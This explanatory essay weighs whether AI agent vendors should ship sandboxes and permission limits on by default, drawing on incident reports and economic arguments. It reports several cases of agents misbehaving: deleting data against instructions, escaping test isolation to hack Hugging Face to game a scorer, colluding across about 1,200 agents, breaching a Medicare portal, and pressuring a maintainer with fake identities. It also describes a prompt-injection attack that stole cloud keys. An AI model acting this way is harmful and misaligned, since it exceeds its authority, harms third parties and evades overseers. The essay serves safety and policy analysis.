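# Should AI agent vendors be required to ship containment by default?

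## What is an AI agent, and what would containment by default mean?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions toward a goal, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. The model on its own only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions, usually with the same access as the person who started the agent. The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, similarly describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. Some agents write code on a programmer's computer. Others browse the web, or answer in a chat window while connecting to outside services.

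AI agents make mistakes and outsiders can trick them, so the companies that sell them have built ways to limit what an agent can do. These limits are called containment when software outside the model enforces them. Whether the law should require companies to ship agents with containment already switched on depends on details that the word "containment" doesn't specify, most of which come up in an ordinary task.

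### One task, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, works through an example request in its guide for developers. A programmer whose project has some failing automated tests types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file in the project.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the programmer's request, some standing instructions, and a list of tools, which are operations the harness will carry out if the model's output calls for them. It sends the prompt to the model, which typically runs on distant servers. On the first turn, the model returns a request to run `npm test`, a common command for running a project's tests. The harness runs the command on the programmer's machine and adds the output, three failures, to the prompt. On the second turn, the model returns a request to read auth.ts and its test file. On the third,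 it returns a request to edit auth.ts and rerun the tests, which now pass. The fourth turn contains only a short report to the programmer, with no tool request, so the loop ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and adds that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

At every turn the model has contributed a piece of text, and nothing on the disk has changed until the harness acted on it. A limit can go in at five points:

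1. Before the loop starts, someone can decide which tools go on the list, how many turns the agent gets and how much money it may use. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the agent before it edited anything.
2. When a tool request arrives, the harness can check it against rules and then run it, block it or ask the user. After a block, the model receives the refusal as its result and typically tries another route.
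3. While a command runs, the operating system can confine it to certain files.
4. When the command tries to contact another computer, a filter can let the connection through or drop it.
5. When the result comes back, the harness can inspect it before adding it to the prompt.

The second and third points are easy to confuse, but they protect against different things. A rule at the second point checks only the text of a command, such as `npm test`. The command's effects depend on the project's scripts, which a stranger may have written. Confinement at the third point applies to whatever the command does and to every program it starts.

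A sandbox does that job. It is an environment, enforced by the operating system or by a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside the real one), that restricts the files, programs and network a process can reach. A permission limit restricts which tools, accounts, data or amounts of money an agent may use, and it mostly operates at the first two points. An egress control limits which outside network destinations an agent may contact, and it belongs to the fourth point.

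### What the limits cover

Containment restricts four things, and a product can be strict about one of them and lax about the next.

File access is the first thing to contain because coding agents use files constantly. Wiesen points out in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that without a sandbox, an agent on a laptop can do everything its user can do. A common compromise lets the agent read almost anything but write only inside the project folder. Some files in that folder still need protection, because an agent that can write to its own settings files can loosen its limits for the next session, as Anthropic warns its users.

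Network destinations matter because data that an agent has read can leave through any open connection. Egress control usually relies on an allowlist, which permits listed addresses and blocks all others. An example from Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, shows what "enforced" means. An early version of the Codex sandbox for Windows changed settings so that ordinary programs would send their traffic to a dead address. Programs that respected the settings could not connect, but a program could ignore them and open its own connection, so Wiesen calls the limit "advisory". The replacement runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows user account and has the firewall block that account's outbound traffic. This works whether or not a program respects the settings, but setup requires an administrator's permission.

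Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a service who is making a request. They extend an agent's reach beyond the machine it runs on. If a key to a company's cloud account leaks, a sandbox on the laptop can't stop a thief from using the key elsewhere. The vendor can keep credentials where the agent cannot read them, or give the agent a weaker substitute. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, for instance, a separate program holds the user's token for GitHub, a site that stores code, and the agent gets only a narrower credential for the current project.

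The fourth category is actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or completing a payment. A bad edit to auth.ts, by contrast, is easy to reverse if an earlier copy exists. Sandboxes help less here because the email leaves through an account that the user connected on purpose. Containing these actions requires permission limits, such as read-only access to a database, outbound email to approved recipients only, and a spending ceiling. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, and that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before it uses a connected tool whose description marks the action as destructive, but that safeguard depends on the tool's maker having marked it.

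### Prompt injection, and why limits outside the model are different

Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads cause it to act against its user's wishes. The agent's loop creates this weakness because the harness adds each tool result, such as a file, a web page or an email, to the same prompt that holds the user's request. Harnesses label each item with its origin, and developers train models to give some origins more weight than others, but a model can still follow an instruction it reads in a file. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender, with hidden instructions that direct the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. This attack needs an agent that can read untrusted material, reach private data and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these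 abilities stops the attack, even if the model would follow the hidden instructions.

That last clause summarizes the case for containment. Developers also train models to resist such instructions, and they run classifiers, which are smaller programs or models that flag suspicious inputs and actions. Both help a great deal. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in one test of prompt injection, single attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5–6% when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. A classifier in Claude Code caught roughly 83% of overeager actions before they ran. These safeguards make harm less frequent, but they don't limit how severe it can be.

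Approval prompts are a middle case. They are a hard limit in the sense that software outside the model holds the action back until someone clicks, but what happens next depends on that person. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the requests they saw. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests from a coding agent are presumably fine. But the company also observed that people pay less attention to each request the more of them they see, a decline known as approval fatigue.

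In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a plausible email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's routine setup steps hid an instruction to read the employee's cloud keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Neither training nor a classifier had much basis for stopping this, because the instruction came from the user, whose wishes both are supposed to respect. Blocking access to the key file or using an egress control to block the outside address would have stopped the theft.

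Unlike training, which shapes an agent's tendencies, containment limits what the agent can do. It is still incomplete, because sandboxes have flaws and data can leave through a permitted address. Fixed limits also block useful actions along with harmful ones, which is roughly why the Frontier Model Forum recommends combining them with classifiers.

### What "by default" adds

Containment by default means containment that is on when a customer first uses the product and stays on until someone deliberately loosens it. It is opt-out, so the customer may still be able to remove it. A sandbox that the user has to turn on with a command is opt-in and doesn't qualify, however strong it is.

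That definition raises four questions: whether the protection exists, whether it starts on, who may turn it off, and what happens if it cannot start, say because the computer lacks a component it needs. In that last case, a fail-open product runs without the protection, while a fail-closed product does not run. This bears on whether a product meets the definition, because a sandbox that is on by default but fails open will be off on some machines without anyone having decided to turn it off.

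The third question also has possible answers other than "the user". An employer's administrator may control the setting. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. The agent itself may also have some control. Anthropic says that when a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can request to run it again outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, it says, the user, another model or nobody reviews the request. If nobody reviews it, it would be odd to say that someone "deliberately" loosened the limit.

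Two Anthropic products show how much the answers can differ. Claude Code is for programmers. Claude Cowork is for general office work on a desktop computer, and its first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. The Claude Code column is based on Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and its related guidance from late 2026.

| | Claude Code | Claude Cowork, first version |
|---|---|---|
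| Does protection exist? | Yes, a sandbox around the commands the agent runs | Yes, a virtual machine around the whole agent |
| Does it start on? | No | Yes |
| Who may turn it off? | The user, unless an administrator locks the setting | No part of the product can grant an exception; the user chooses which folder to share |
| What if it cannot start? | Commands run without it (fail-open), unless someone changes a setting | The product does not work (fail-closed) |

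Claude Code and Cowork both "have a sandbox" in the ordinary sense. Anthropic reasoned that a programmer can judge whether a command is safe to approve and an office worker often can't, so Claude Code relies on approval prompts, while Cowork had a fixed boundary. Cowork failed closed, so any fault in starting the virtual machine left customers with a product they could not use. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop outside the machine, while the code that the agent runs stayed inside.

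### Who the parties are

A rule about defaults has to fall on somebody, and an agent usually has several companies and people behind it. The model developer trains the model. The vendor supplies the agent product, whether or not it trained the model. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and grants it access, and the user is whoever gives it tasks. A third party is anyone harmed by the agent who neither sold it nor chose to use it, such as the customer whose records leak from a deployer's database. (The Frontier Model Forum uses "third party" more loosely, for the shops and websites that agents deal with, and it lists the makers of tools and harnesses as a separate group.)

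One firm or person often holds several of these roles. Anthropic develops Claude, sells Claude Code, and uses it internally. A freelance programmer who installs Claude Code is both deployer and user. The roles can also be split between companies. Anthropic offers its harness as a component for other companies' products, and companies that build on it become vendors of an agent whose model they did not train. Codex can also send its prompts to another supplier's model. So the party that writes the default settings may not be the one that made the model or the one that decides which accounts the agent can access.

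Which of these, if any, should the law specify: that protection exists, that it is on by default, who may turn it off, or what happens when it fails?

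## Who is harmed when an agent does something it should not?

Whether the law should specify any of these things depends partly on who gets hurt when an agent goes wrong. A programmer who loses files to an agent chose that agent and can tighten its settings or switch to a rival, which gives the vendor a reason to improve. Someone whose data is taken by a stranger's agent has no such influence on the vendor. The documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 include victims of both kinds. For a rule about defaults, the source of the harm matters at least as much as who the victim was. In these incidents, most of the harm to users came from publicly available products, while nearly all of the serious harm to third parties came from AI companies' own tests.

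### Users and deployers

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for writing and hosting software. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent's output had indicated that this was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized within days, promised a refund, and said the company would automatically separate the databases agents work on from live ones.

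A similar accident happened to an expert in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), posted on X that an agent kept deleting her email inbox after she messaged it to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that people run on their own machines and connect to their accounts. Yue had told it to check with her before acting. By her account, that instruction was lost when the software condensed a long session, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. The instruction existed only in the prompt, so no software outside the model enforced it. Because OpenClaw is free, she also had no seller to ask for a refund.

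Later losses may have been larger. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers reports from multiple developers that an OpenAI model had deleted their files and entire working databases without permission. It is an entry in an incident database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The entry's summary is AI-generated and relies on the developers' reports, so it is better evidence that such losses happen than of how common they are.

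These cases give some support to the idea that vendors respond when their own customers lose something, since Replit promised a fix within days. But other vendors don't seem to have learned much from this, because a year later developers were reporting the same kind of loss from another company's model.

Harm to users can also be hard to separate from harm to third parties. Lemkin's database held other people's details. Those people lost nothing, because the agent deleted the records and Lemkin restored them. If the agent had published the records instead, they would have been third-party victims of a tool they had probably never heard of.

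### Third parties

The best documented case of harm to a third party, and probably the most serious, is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but some of them gained it and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face's internal systems.

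Hugging Face had no part in the test. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices on behalf of two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how an automated scorer would grade them, and they hoped Hugging Face's data would contain clues. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to fool, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

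Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose agents were responsible. The company reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. In a fuller account, OpenAI later reported that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one, obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

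The incident also had smaller victims. OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) reported that the agents had used an application belonging to a customer of the cloud-computing company Modal Labs as a base for the main attack.

The Australian case involved a much more ordinary task. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access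 to patient records or personal information. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the information "not particularly sensitive". The direct loss was therefore small, although the government closed the portal, moved the data and set up an inquiry. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the agents might have compromised three other government systems.

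Much of the anger in Canberra was about the delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the government until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on 18 July, but the tabled documents date it to 19 June, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also dates it to June.

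OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models attacked real organizations, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. It has not named the victims:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target of the exercise. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's September account adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
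- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into that company's database.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

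Of the three organizations in the July report, Anthropic had managed to reach two by the time it published. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

Two other large developers have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Hardly any of these victims seem to have received anything beyond technical help:

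| Victim | When the harm occurred | Who made it public | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible | Asked for $100 million of computing; OpenAI had not agreed by late July |
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 19 June 2026 | The prime minister, on 24 September | No payment reported |
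| Organizations attacked in Anthropic's tests | January to July 2026 | Anthropic, on 30 July and in September | Help with repairs; no payment reported |

The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes the first entry. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for the computing power and for a complete record of what the agents had done, but did not sue. OpenAI instead helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its restricted programme for cyber defenders. (California did sue OpenAI over the attack, in November.)

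### Laboratory tests and shipped products

Every case in that table comes from inside an AI company. The Hugging Face agents were running in an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never meant to release. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Anthropic's four cases happened in tests it ran with an outside partner. A law requiring vendors to ship products with containment switched on would not have applied to any of these cases, because none involved a shipped product.

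That makes the break-ins of 2026 weaker evidence that customers' agents need stricter defaults. They are still relevant to containment in general, because it failed in different ways. OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they found a way through. Anthropic and its partner mistakenly believed they had cut off internet access, and Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. A government tester in Britain had deliberately left internet access open.

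The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates advanced models before and after release. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. A human reviewer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

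The count is useful because AISI reports the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI reports that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and errors in some of the task prompts led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The 8% overall rate therefore applies to a hard and partly broken hacking exercise on the open internet, and is not an estimate of how often a customer's agent attacks strangers.

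The same behaviour might reach customers, because some of the models involved, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7, are also used in products. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. It also tested its product safeguards against the three incidents it had studied closely. The cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two later models did so about 30% of the time, an improvement but not enough to rule out the behaviour in products.

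The Medicare breach is the hardest case to reconcile with this reassurance. No one had asked that agent to attack anything. It was looking up public spending on medicines, a job a customer might well give an agent, and it broke into a server when it couldn't get the data. The agent lacked the safeguards of a public product, so the case doesn't show that a shipped agent would have done the same, but it does suggest that the risk isn't limited to hacking exercises.

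### Third-party harm from agents in ordinary use

Evidence that agents in ordinary use have harmed third parties exists, but there isn't much of it, and the known losses are small.

In one case, an Australian user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), which issued advice after ABC News reported the case in August, the assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. That customer had no say over which agent the user chose or how it was set up. The harm was small, but a user has little reason to prevent this kind of harm when they get what they wanted.

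In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library Matplotlib, rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh, who described the incident on his own blog, had to deal with the damage to his reputation, while the agent's operator stayed anonymous.

Hijacked agents can spread harm more widely. That same month, an attacker exploited an AI agent that Cline, a maker of coding tools, was using to sort bug reports, and was then able to publish a tampered version of Cline's software. The tampered version had about 4,000 downloads before Cline withdrew it, according to the security firm Snyk. It installed OpenClaw on people's computers without asking. This intrusion was mild compared with what the same access would have allowed. The people affected had chosen Cline's coding tool, but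 not the agent that sorted its bug reports.

In early 2026, security researchers also found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. An exposed agent endangers its owner and anyone whose messages or files it can read. The number of exposed machines measures how many people could be harmed, so it would be a mistake to add it to a list of actual losses.

The case for protecting third parties from shipped agents currently rests more on predicted damage than on recorded damage. The prediction is reasonable, because the laboratory incidents show what the underlying models can do, and the gym and Matplotlib cases show that agents in private hands already act against people who never agreed to deal with them. But the evidence does not show that uncontained products have already caused heavy losses to outsiders.

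### Why the record is incomplete

This short list may be incomplete, because third-party victims often don't know what happened to them. The two organizations that Anthropic reached learned of the attacks only because Anthropic searched its own logs and told them. It could do that because it had run the tests itself. When a customer's agent does something similar from a laptop, it is much less clear who would look for the attack or admit responsibility.

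Disclosure has also depended heavily on what companies choose to count as an incident. SiliconANGLE reported that when OpenAI agents used a German wiki to exchange messages, OpenAI filed the episode under research rather than security, and so did not announce it as it had the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) noted that some safety researchers doubted whether a voluntary reporting framework could be relied on. OpenAI disclosed more incidents once it had its own framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) followed a month later, and included two that OpenAI rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they occurred. The rise in reported incidents during 2026 therefore partly reflects companies starting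 to look for them.

The Next Web slightly overstated its case when it argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had found their agents' break-outs only through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. OpenAI says an automated security alert on 19 July started the investigation that connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face. The alert came six days after the attack had ended and three days after Hugging Face had gone public, too late to limit the loss.

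Few counts of harmful runs include the total number of runs, and those that do come from tests. In July Anthropic reported that six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500, had attacked real organizations. That review missed some runs with internet access, including the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as severe. Anthropic's figures can't be compared directly with AISI's 10 in 122, because the tasks, models and internet access all differed. There is no comparable published count of harmful and total sessions for agents that customers use.

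Loss figures are even scarcer, and most of the few available are costs to the company whose agents caused the trouble. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said its new controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. Hugging Face demanded $100 million in computing power, which may bear little relation to what the clean-up cost. The Australian government has to pay for a closed portal and an inquiry, and nobody has tried to estimate the value of the gym customer's lost place on a waiting list.

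## Why might the market supply too little containment?

The recorded losses from shipped agents are too few to show how much harm containment would prevent. The economic case for requiring it rests on an argument about incentives, which has five premises:

1. Containment costs the user something, mostly convenience.
2. It averts harm to the user and to third parties.
3. Buyers count only their own share of that harm, and vendors build what buyers will pay for.
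4. No bargain, contract, reputation or law brings the third parties' losses back to the buyer or the vendor.
5. Some remedy would avert those losses at a lower cost than the losses themselves.

If all five hold, the market supplies too little containment and a rule could improve matters. Economists mostly disagree about the last two.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, containing an agent costs each user 10 a year in blocked commands, extra setup and slower work. Containment reduces expected harm by 6 a year to the user and 9 to third parties. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so the 9 could be a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 9,000.

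The buyer declines containment because it costs 10 and would save them only 6. It would also have saved other people 9, for a total of 15, so society is worse off by 5 for every such user. Neither side has made a mistake, since a vendor that insisted on containment would lose the sale. Economists call the 9 an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction.

If the user's own expected harm rises to 12, the user accepts containment out of self-interest, and third parties get protection worth 9 even though nobody considered them. The externality is as large as before but no longer affects the decision. Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, calls such externalities "inframarginal" and argues that analysts make a serious mistake when they infer a market failure from the presence of an externality. This is a good objection to a rule aimed at people with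 valuable systems, who already have reason to be careful. It has less force for a hobbyist who runs an agent on an empty spare laptop and has little to lose if the agent harms others.

If the user's harm is again 6 and the vendor must pay half of any third-party harm, each uncontained agent costs the vendor 4.5 a year, which it adds to the price. Containment then costs the buyer a net 4 (10 in convenience, less 6 in averted harm) but saves 4.5, so the buyer chooses it. Any vendor share above four-ninths of the 9 in third-party harm is enough. But this result depends on the buyer knowing that their own harm is 6. If they put it at 3, containment would seem to cost a net 7, and making the vendor pay half would no longer be enough, though making it pay all would be.

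### Three failures with different remedies

The example assumes that buyers know their own risk and can tell whether containment works, which leaves harm to third parties as the only market failure. If either assumption is wrong, the market can supply too little containment even when no third party is at risk.

| Failure | How it looks in the example | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | Containment saves the user 6 and strangers 9; the buyer knows this and declines to pay 10 | Make the vendor or user pay for strangers' losses, or require containment |
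| Buyers cannot judge security | Containment would save the user 12, but the buyer can't tell a sound product from a weak one | Testing, certification, warranties |
| Users misjudge their own risk | Containment would save the user 12, but the user believes it would save 5 | Better information, or a protective default |

An opt-out default helps users who misjudge the value of containment, because they keep a worthwhile protection by doing nothing. It does less to correct the externality. A user who correctly values containment at 6 gains 4 a year by switching it off, and will do so unless the effort outweighs that gain. If harm to strangers is the main reason for a rule, the rule must specify who may loosen the limits and how easily.

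### Could third parties bargain for protection?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people affected by an externality can often settle it themselves. Dourado illustrates this with a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. If a fence costs less than the damage, one of them will build or pay for it no matter which one the law holds liable, provided that their rights are clear and bargaining is easy. Steven Cheung found that apple farmers routinely paid beekeepers to pollinate their orchards, a case economists had cited as a textbook market failure.

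In the example, third parties could offer the user anything between 4 and 9 to contain the agent, and both sides would gain. They don't, because neither side knows who the other will be. Hugging Face, for example, did not know about the test, so it could not have negotiated with OpenAI about it.

Dourado answers that an intermediary often steps in when direct bargaining is impractical. Smokers and non-smokers in a bar don't negotiate with each other; the owner sets a smoking rule, and earns the most by choosing the one customers value most. For some harms from agents, a business is in a similar position to the bar owner. When an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system, the gym had a reason to fix the system because it served both the user and the customer who lost a place. An employer likewise bears most of the damage that its employees' agents do to one another. But when an agent attacks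 a stranger's server, usually no single business has both the user and the victim as customers.

Informal pressure can also work among firms that deal with each other repeatedly. Dourado draws on interviews in which staff at internet providers said that a provider could expect threats from the others if it ignored abuse coming from its network. The large AI companies and the platforms they depend on are a similarly small group, and OpenAI did help Hugging Face investigate. But this pressure only works if the victim knows who did the harm. Scott Shambaugh could not pressure the operator of the agent that attacked him in a blog post, because the operator was anonymous.

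Contracts between vendors and buyers don't include third parties, and they have done little for security even between those who sign them. Hahn and Layne-Farrar (2006), in *Law and Economics of Software Security*, found that off-the-shelf software didn't come with terms that put security costs on the developer, although large custom projects sometimes did. They attribute this to the number of parties involved, since a breach may be the fault of the programmer, the customer's IT staff, a careless user or the internet provider. A promise from one of them may also lead the others to take less care.

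Reputation is a better objection, because a damaged reputation costs the vendor money without any agreement. In 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features for two months so that about 8,500 people could work on security, at an estimated cost of at least $200 million. Hahn and Layne-Farrar take this and similar efforts as evidence that bad publicity disciplines vendors. They also cite a study by Katherine Campbell and colleagues, which found that share prices from 1995 to 2000 fell significantly after breaches that exposed confidential data but did not react significantly to other breaches. Reputation therefore makes the firm bear the cost of only some harms. In the example, it would have to turn 4 of the third parties' 9 into a loss for the vendor. That is plausible for a widely publicized break-in, but much less so for harms that victims never trace to an agent.

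### Buyers who cannot judge security

Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, explains the buyer's problem with George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting a good car will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers realize that only bad cars are on offer, the price falls to $1,000. The good cars go unsold even though some buyers would have paid $3,000 for one.

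Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, apply this argument to software. Vendors can say their products are secure, but buyers have no reason to believe them and won't pay extra, so vendors have little reason to invest in security. Often even the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is. Hahn and Layne-Farrar correct the argument by noting that every copy of a program is identical, so the difficulty is in comparing rival products. This version fits agents well. Two products may both advertise a sandbox when one of them lets the agent run without it if the sandbox fails, and few buyers would discover that before something went wrong.

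The car market eventually dealt with its lemons through warranties and vehicle-history reports, and Hahn and Layne-Farrar expected independent ratings to do the same for software. But the testing laboratory they gave as an example, which evaluated financial software, had certified only one product in its first three years. Anderson points out that when vendors pay for their own evaluations, they look for the evaluator who will ask the fewest questions.

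The US government avoided that problem with the Orange Book, a set of security criteria that the Department of Defense published in 1985, because the government was both the evaluator and the customer. Industry built the secure systems, but agencies declined to buy them because they were slower and did less than ordinary ones. A buyer can use a trustworthy rating to judge what containment is worth to them, but they still won't buy it if it is worth 6 to them and the price is 10.

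### Users who misjudge their own risk

Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone who declines protection has misjudged the risk. In the early 2000s CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that tracks security incidents, found that most intrusions exploited known flaws for which countermeasures already existed. Skipping some of the fixes could still be sensible, because installing them all would take so long. Hahn and Layne-Farrar estimated the time using CERT's count of 5,500 flaws in 2002. If only 5% affected a given company, and an administrator spent 15 minutes reading about each of those and an hour installing each fix, the job would take about 43 working days.

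The same caution applies to a programmer who switches off an agent's sandbox. The programmer may be underestimating the danger, or may have noticed that the sandbox blocks half of the day's work. The accidents described earlier suggest that misjudgment does happen, since Summer Yue, an expert, relied on an instruction in a prompt for a guarantee that only software outside the model could provide, but they don't show how common it is. Given this uncertainty, a protective default burdens users fairly little, because those with a good reason to loosen it can do so.

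### Misplaced incentives and the race to market

Anderson argues that, in general, security fails when the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers if it fails. His evidence comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and waves of fraud followed. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. They behaved differently because they bore the losses, since they knew no more about cash machines than European banks did.

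The economist Hal Varian observed that computer owners might pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft. Similarly, an AI agent's vendor can prevent harm through its choice of default settings more cheaply than almost anyone else can, but it may pay for very little of the harm that occurs.

Competition for customers can worsen the undersupply. Anderson lists three features of software markets: products become more valuable as more people use them, the first copy is expensive but later copies are nearly free, and switching is costly for customers. Together these favour whichever company gets big first, so it is rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A company trying to establish a platform must also please the developers who build on it, and strict security makes their work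 harder. Anderson uses this to explain why Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little security, and why most programs ran with full administrator rights even on the more secure Windows NT.

Agents share some of these features. An agent is more useful when it works with many outside tools, and a strict default will break some of those connections. Switching costs are less clear, since moving from one coding agent to another may take little effort. Easy switching doesn't obviously favour containment, though, because a customer annoyed by blocked commands can leave just as easily as one worried about safety. Anderson and Moore also warn that once a platform has won its market, its owner tends to add more security than customers need, to lock them in. An agent vendor could do the same by presenting a block on a rival's tools as containment.

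### When one user's safety depends on another's

The worked example treats each user separately, but in a network the value of one person's precautions depends on what others do. Anderson and Moore describe a model by Varian with three cases, using a medieval city as the illustration. If the city is under siege and each family guards a stretch of wall, safety depends on the laziest family. If champions settle the dispute in single combat, safety depends on the best knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on everyone's combined effort. When safety depends on combined effort, the participant with the most to gain relative to cost does the work and the rest free-ride. When it depends on the least effort anyone makes, the participant with the least to gain sets the level of safety for everyone, and adding participants makes the system less reliable.

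The hijacking of Cline's agent looks like a weakest-link case, because other companies' precautions with their own agents did nothing to protect the people who downloaded Cline's tampered software. In such cases, a minimum standard for everyone does more good than extra spending by companies that are already careful.

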